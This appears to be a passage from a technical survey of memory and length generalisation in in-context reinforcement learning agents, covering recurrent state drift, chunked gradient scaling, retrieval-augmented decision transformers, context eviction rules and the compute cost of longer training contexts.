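A recurrent model accepts a history of any length, but its state can drift to values that never occurred in training. Suppose one entry of the state starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by $a$ and then adds 1. After $t$ steps it equals $(1-a^t)/(1-a)$. If training contexts are 2,048 steps long and $a=0.99$, the entry gets very close to its limit of 100 well within that length, so it barely changes on longer histories. With $a=0.9999$, it is about 1,850 after 2,048 steps and approaches 10,000 on longer histories, more than five times any value from training.

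In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found such drift in language models. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. Several recurrent models predicted text much worse beyond their training length. Shorter training texts, larger models and longer training all made this failure more likely. The models also depended too heavily on the first tokens of a text, even when those tokens were far away.

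Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to a model overfitting to the states it reaches in short training texts, which always start from a state of zeros. They call this the unexplored states hypothesis. To test it, they trained three Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps from different starting states and ran them on up to 32,000 tokens. The repaired models had even larger states than the originals at almost every position, so large values alone do not cause the failure.

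| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise fitted to the means and variances of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of a different text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

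The models did better the closer their starting states came to real ones, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked on sequences of 128,000.

Stable predictions do not guarantee exact memory, however. After fine-tuning with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model could find a five-digit number anywhere in 256,000 tokens. But when a small model trained on sequences of 50 to 100 symbols had to copy sequences of 300, starting from real states raised its accuracy only from 27% to 47%. Recalling one goal location is closer to finding the number, while recalling the results of many bandit arms is closer to copying the sequence.

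Agents would need the version of this training that continues the same history. In language modelling, a state from a different text does little harm because the model can soon rely on the new text. For an agent, a different history usually means a different task, so training on such states would teach it not to rely on its long-term memory. RAD already carries memory from one part of a history to the next. The usual training of recurrent agents does the same within a task, but it cannot cover states that arise only after the task's last training episode. For example, Lu and colleagues' GRU agent was never trained on a state from a seventeenth attempt.

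Other remedies change the recurrence or how training reaches earlier states. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) traces the state's long-run behaviour to the spectrum of the transition matrix, which corresponds to $a$ in the example above. Earlier methods instead rescaled Mamba's time steps, which adjusts how fast old information decays.

*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) concerns the training signal that passes from later errors back to earlier states. On a recall task, a model that received the complete signal reached 96.3% accuracy. When Jiang cut the signal every 128 tokens, accuracy stayed at 0.6%, because only a later question reveals whether the model stored the right fact. Agents face the same difficulty when they must remember a goal location or the payout of an arm.

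Jiang's method divides a sequence into chunks and multiplies the backward signal $\lambda_k$ at each boundary by a positive number $\gamma_k$:

$$\lambda_{k-1}=q_{k-1}+\bar J_k^{\top}(\gamma_k\lambda_k).$$

Here $q_{k-1}$ is the signal from the current chunk's own errors, and $\bar J_k$ describes how the chunk's final state depends on its first. The factor $\gamma_k$ corrects the size of the signal at that boundary without changing its direction. Ordinary training sets $\gamma_k=1$. Setting $\gamma_k=0$ cuts the signal, as RAD does beyond its latest five compressions in Dark Room. On a task where the model must remember a new set of rules and apply it repeatedly, Jiang reports that the method beat ordinary training in all 16 comparisons at lengths of 16,000 to 128,000, by an average of 6.58 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tried it on an in-context agent, but it addresses the part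 of RAD's training that Ma and colleagues found hardest.

A model may also learn to rely too little on its long-term memory if its short-term memory is too good. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) studied language models that combine a sliding window with linear attention, and found that shorter windows led to better retrieval from long texts. A long window is probably enough for most training examples, so the model gets little training in using its long-term memory. Randomly varying the window size during training preserved performance on short texts as well. Developers could vary RAD's $K$ in the same way.

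### Retrieval from an external store

Instead of compressing old episodes, an agent can store them unchanged and look up a few excerpts at a time. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, built such an agent, RA-DT. Its input holds only the latest 50 transitions. After every episode, the program cuts the whole episode into pieces, and an embedding model turns each piece into a vector that serves as its address. Choosing an action then takes four steps:

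1. The embedding model turns the agent's recent transitions into a query vector.
2. A search finds the stored pieces whose addresses are most similar to the query.
3. The program ranks these pieces by $s_{\text{rel}}+\alpha s_u$, where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the similarity and $s_u$ is the return of the episode the piece came from. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. The transformer attends to the best pieces through separate attention layers and predicts the action.

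Each retrieved piece also includes the transitions that followed the similar situation, so the agent can see the outcome. The number of retrieved pieces doesn't grow with the store, which protects the model from dilution and untrained lengths. In training, the store holds many tasks, and $s_u$ gives a bonus to pieces from the current task rather than to those with high returns. Performance fell when Schmied and colleagues removed this bonus.

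RA-DT ran for 40 episodes in three Dark Rooms, with episodes of 100, 200 and 800 steps. AD and DPT had contexts of two episodes, up to 1,600 transitions. RA-DT ended ahead of both in every room and was nearly optimal in the smallest. In the larger rooms it improved but stayed below the optimum, because finding the goal requires systematic exploration, which memory alone does not provide. The same transformer without retrieval did not improve. In a maze task with 30 episodes, RA-DT was the only method that improved, though its reward was about 0.4 in new mazes and 0.65 in training mazes.

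A run in the largest room produces 32,000 transitions. The agent reads only 50 recent ones and a few excerpts at a time, but all 32,000 remain available to it. The short input also made training almost seven times as fast as it was for the baselines. The agent acted slightly more slowly than the baselines when it searched at every step, but about as fast when it searched less often.

Ranking by return suits Dark Room, where a successful episode contains everything the agent needs, but it would work less well for a bandit. If the store treated each short run of pulls as an episode, the evidence against bad arms would come from runs with low returns. The search would rarely select those runs, so the agent could lose access to that evidence even though it is still stored.

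Retrieval also fails to help when the model has not learned to use past attempts. On held-out robot tasks and video games, RA-DT scored higher on average than the baselines, but none of the methods improved from one episode to the next. Schmied and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict the next action does not learn which actions were good. In Dark Room, RA-DT sometimes repeated poor actions from its context. A larger memory can prolong this repetition by supplying more examples to copy.

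### Choosing what to evict

The cheapest change is to keep the fixed window and drop something other than the oldest transition. Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni, in *ICR-RL*, compared four rules for doing so. Their agent works differently from AD and DPT. It uses TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables, to predict the long-term value of each action from a table of past states, actions and value estimates. It then updates the estimates with its own predictions and usually picks the action with the highest value. While there is space, a new episode enters the table only if its return exceeds 95% of those already there. Once the table is full, one of these rules takes over:

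- *Latest episodes* drops the oldest transitions, like AD's queue.
- *Naive de-duplication* finds pairs of transitions with nearly the same state and action and drops one of each pair.
- *Embedding de-duplication* does the same with the transformer's internal representations.
- *Reward variance* keeps a mixture of unusually good and unusually bad episodes.

Schiff and colleagues tested the rules on simple control problems such as balancing a pole. Naive de-duplication performed best and was still improving hundreds of episodes after the table had filled up. Keeping the latest episodes performed worst. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the other rules. According to the results caption, they at first beat a table that was never updated but seemed to fail as the episodes went on, while according to the main text, all of them continued to improve.

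With a good eviction rule, keeping 512 transitions worked about as well as keeping roughly 8,000, and running time fell by nearly 40%. In a separate test on one of the problems, however, the largest table did best. The agent also received extra rewards for partial progress on every step, which made any single success less important to keep. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about protecting the record of a single visit to a goal.

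De-duplication probably works because a competent agent's latest episodes contain many copies of the same good behaviour and few examples of the alternatives. In the idealised bandit with five arms and a window of 50, keeping a single pull of every arm would stop the agent from losing reward by retrying arms it had forgotten. With noisy rewards, though, repeated pulls improve the estimate of each arm's value, so the rule should keep several per arm. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3 after one pull and 0.095 after ten.

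An eviction rule can also bias the context if it depends on rewards. If it keeps only the highest-reward pulls of an arm, the arm's average reward in the context is too high, and a DPT model trained on unfiltered data will not have learned to correct for that. A rule based only on states and actions mostly avoids this bias. AD has a different problem. It infers the stage of learning from the sequence of episodes, and a selection of distinct transitions does not resemble any stage of the source algorithm's training. Developers would have to apply the same eviction rule to AD's training contexts.

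### Training on longer contexts from the start

The most direct remedy is to train on histories as long as those the agent will have at test time. This requires no new architecture and removes the length mismatch up to the new limit. However, Laskin and colleagues note in their conclusion that most environments of interest have long episodes, and that handling several of these together requires a stronger long-sequence model than theirs.

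A rough count shows how the cost grows. A transformer with $N$ layers and vectors of dimension $d$ needs about

$$2Nn(12d^2+2nd)$$

operations to process $n$ tokens. The first term covers the work on each token separately and the second covers attention. For Ma and colleagues' AD model in Dark Room, with $N=4$ and $d=64$, this gives 153 million operations for 240 tokens, close to the 144.8 million they report. For the whole 1,000-transition history, or 3,000 tokens, it gives 10.4 billion, 68 times as many. The attention term alone grows 156-fold, but at short lengths it accounts for less than half of the work.

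These figures overstate the added compute in two ways. First, a training sequence of 1,000 transitions contains 12.5 times as many actions to predict as one of 80, so the compute per predicted action rises only about fivefold. Second, an agent that keeps its whole history never has to renumber or drop a token, so it can reuse its cached keys and values. Processing the three tokens of a new transition would then take about 10 million operations at the end of the history, compared with the 27.8 million that RAD used per action, though caching between compressions would reduce RAD's figure too. For small models, a long context therefore adds mainly to training compute and to the memory needed for a cache that grows with every step.

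Longer contexts can also slow learning, as they did at first for the long-window AD model in Delayed-Bandit. In Dark Room, each 1,000-transition history contains hundreds of 80-transition segments but only one full-length segment, so training on full-length segments gives the model far less variety in where its context begins.

That single cut always starts with the source algorithm's first step. When the run passes 1,000 transitions and the window has to slide, the model therefore sees contexts that start partway through a history, which it never saw in training. AD's random cuts prevent this problem. Developers who want the agent to continue beyond the longest history they can fit in the window would need to include some of these contexts in training, even if that means collecting longer source histories.
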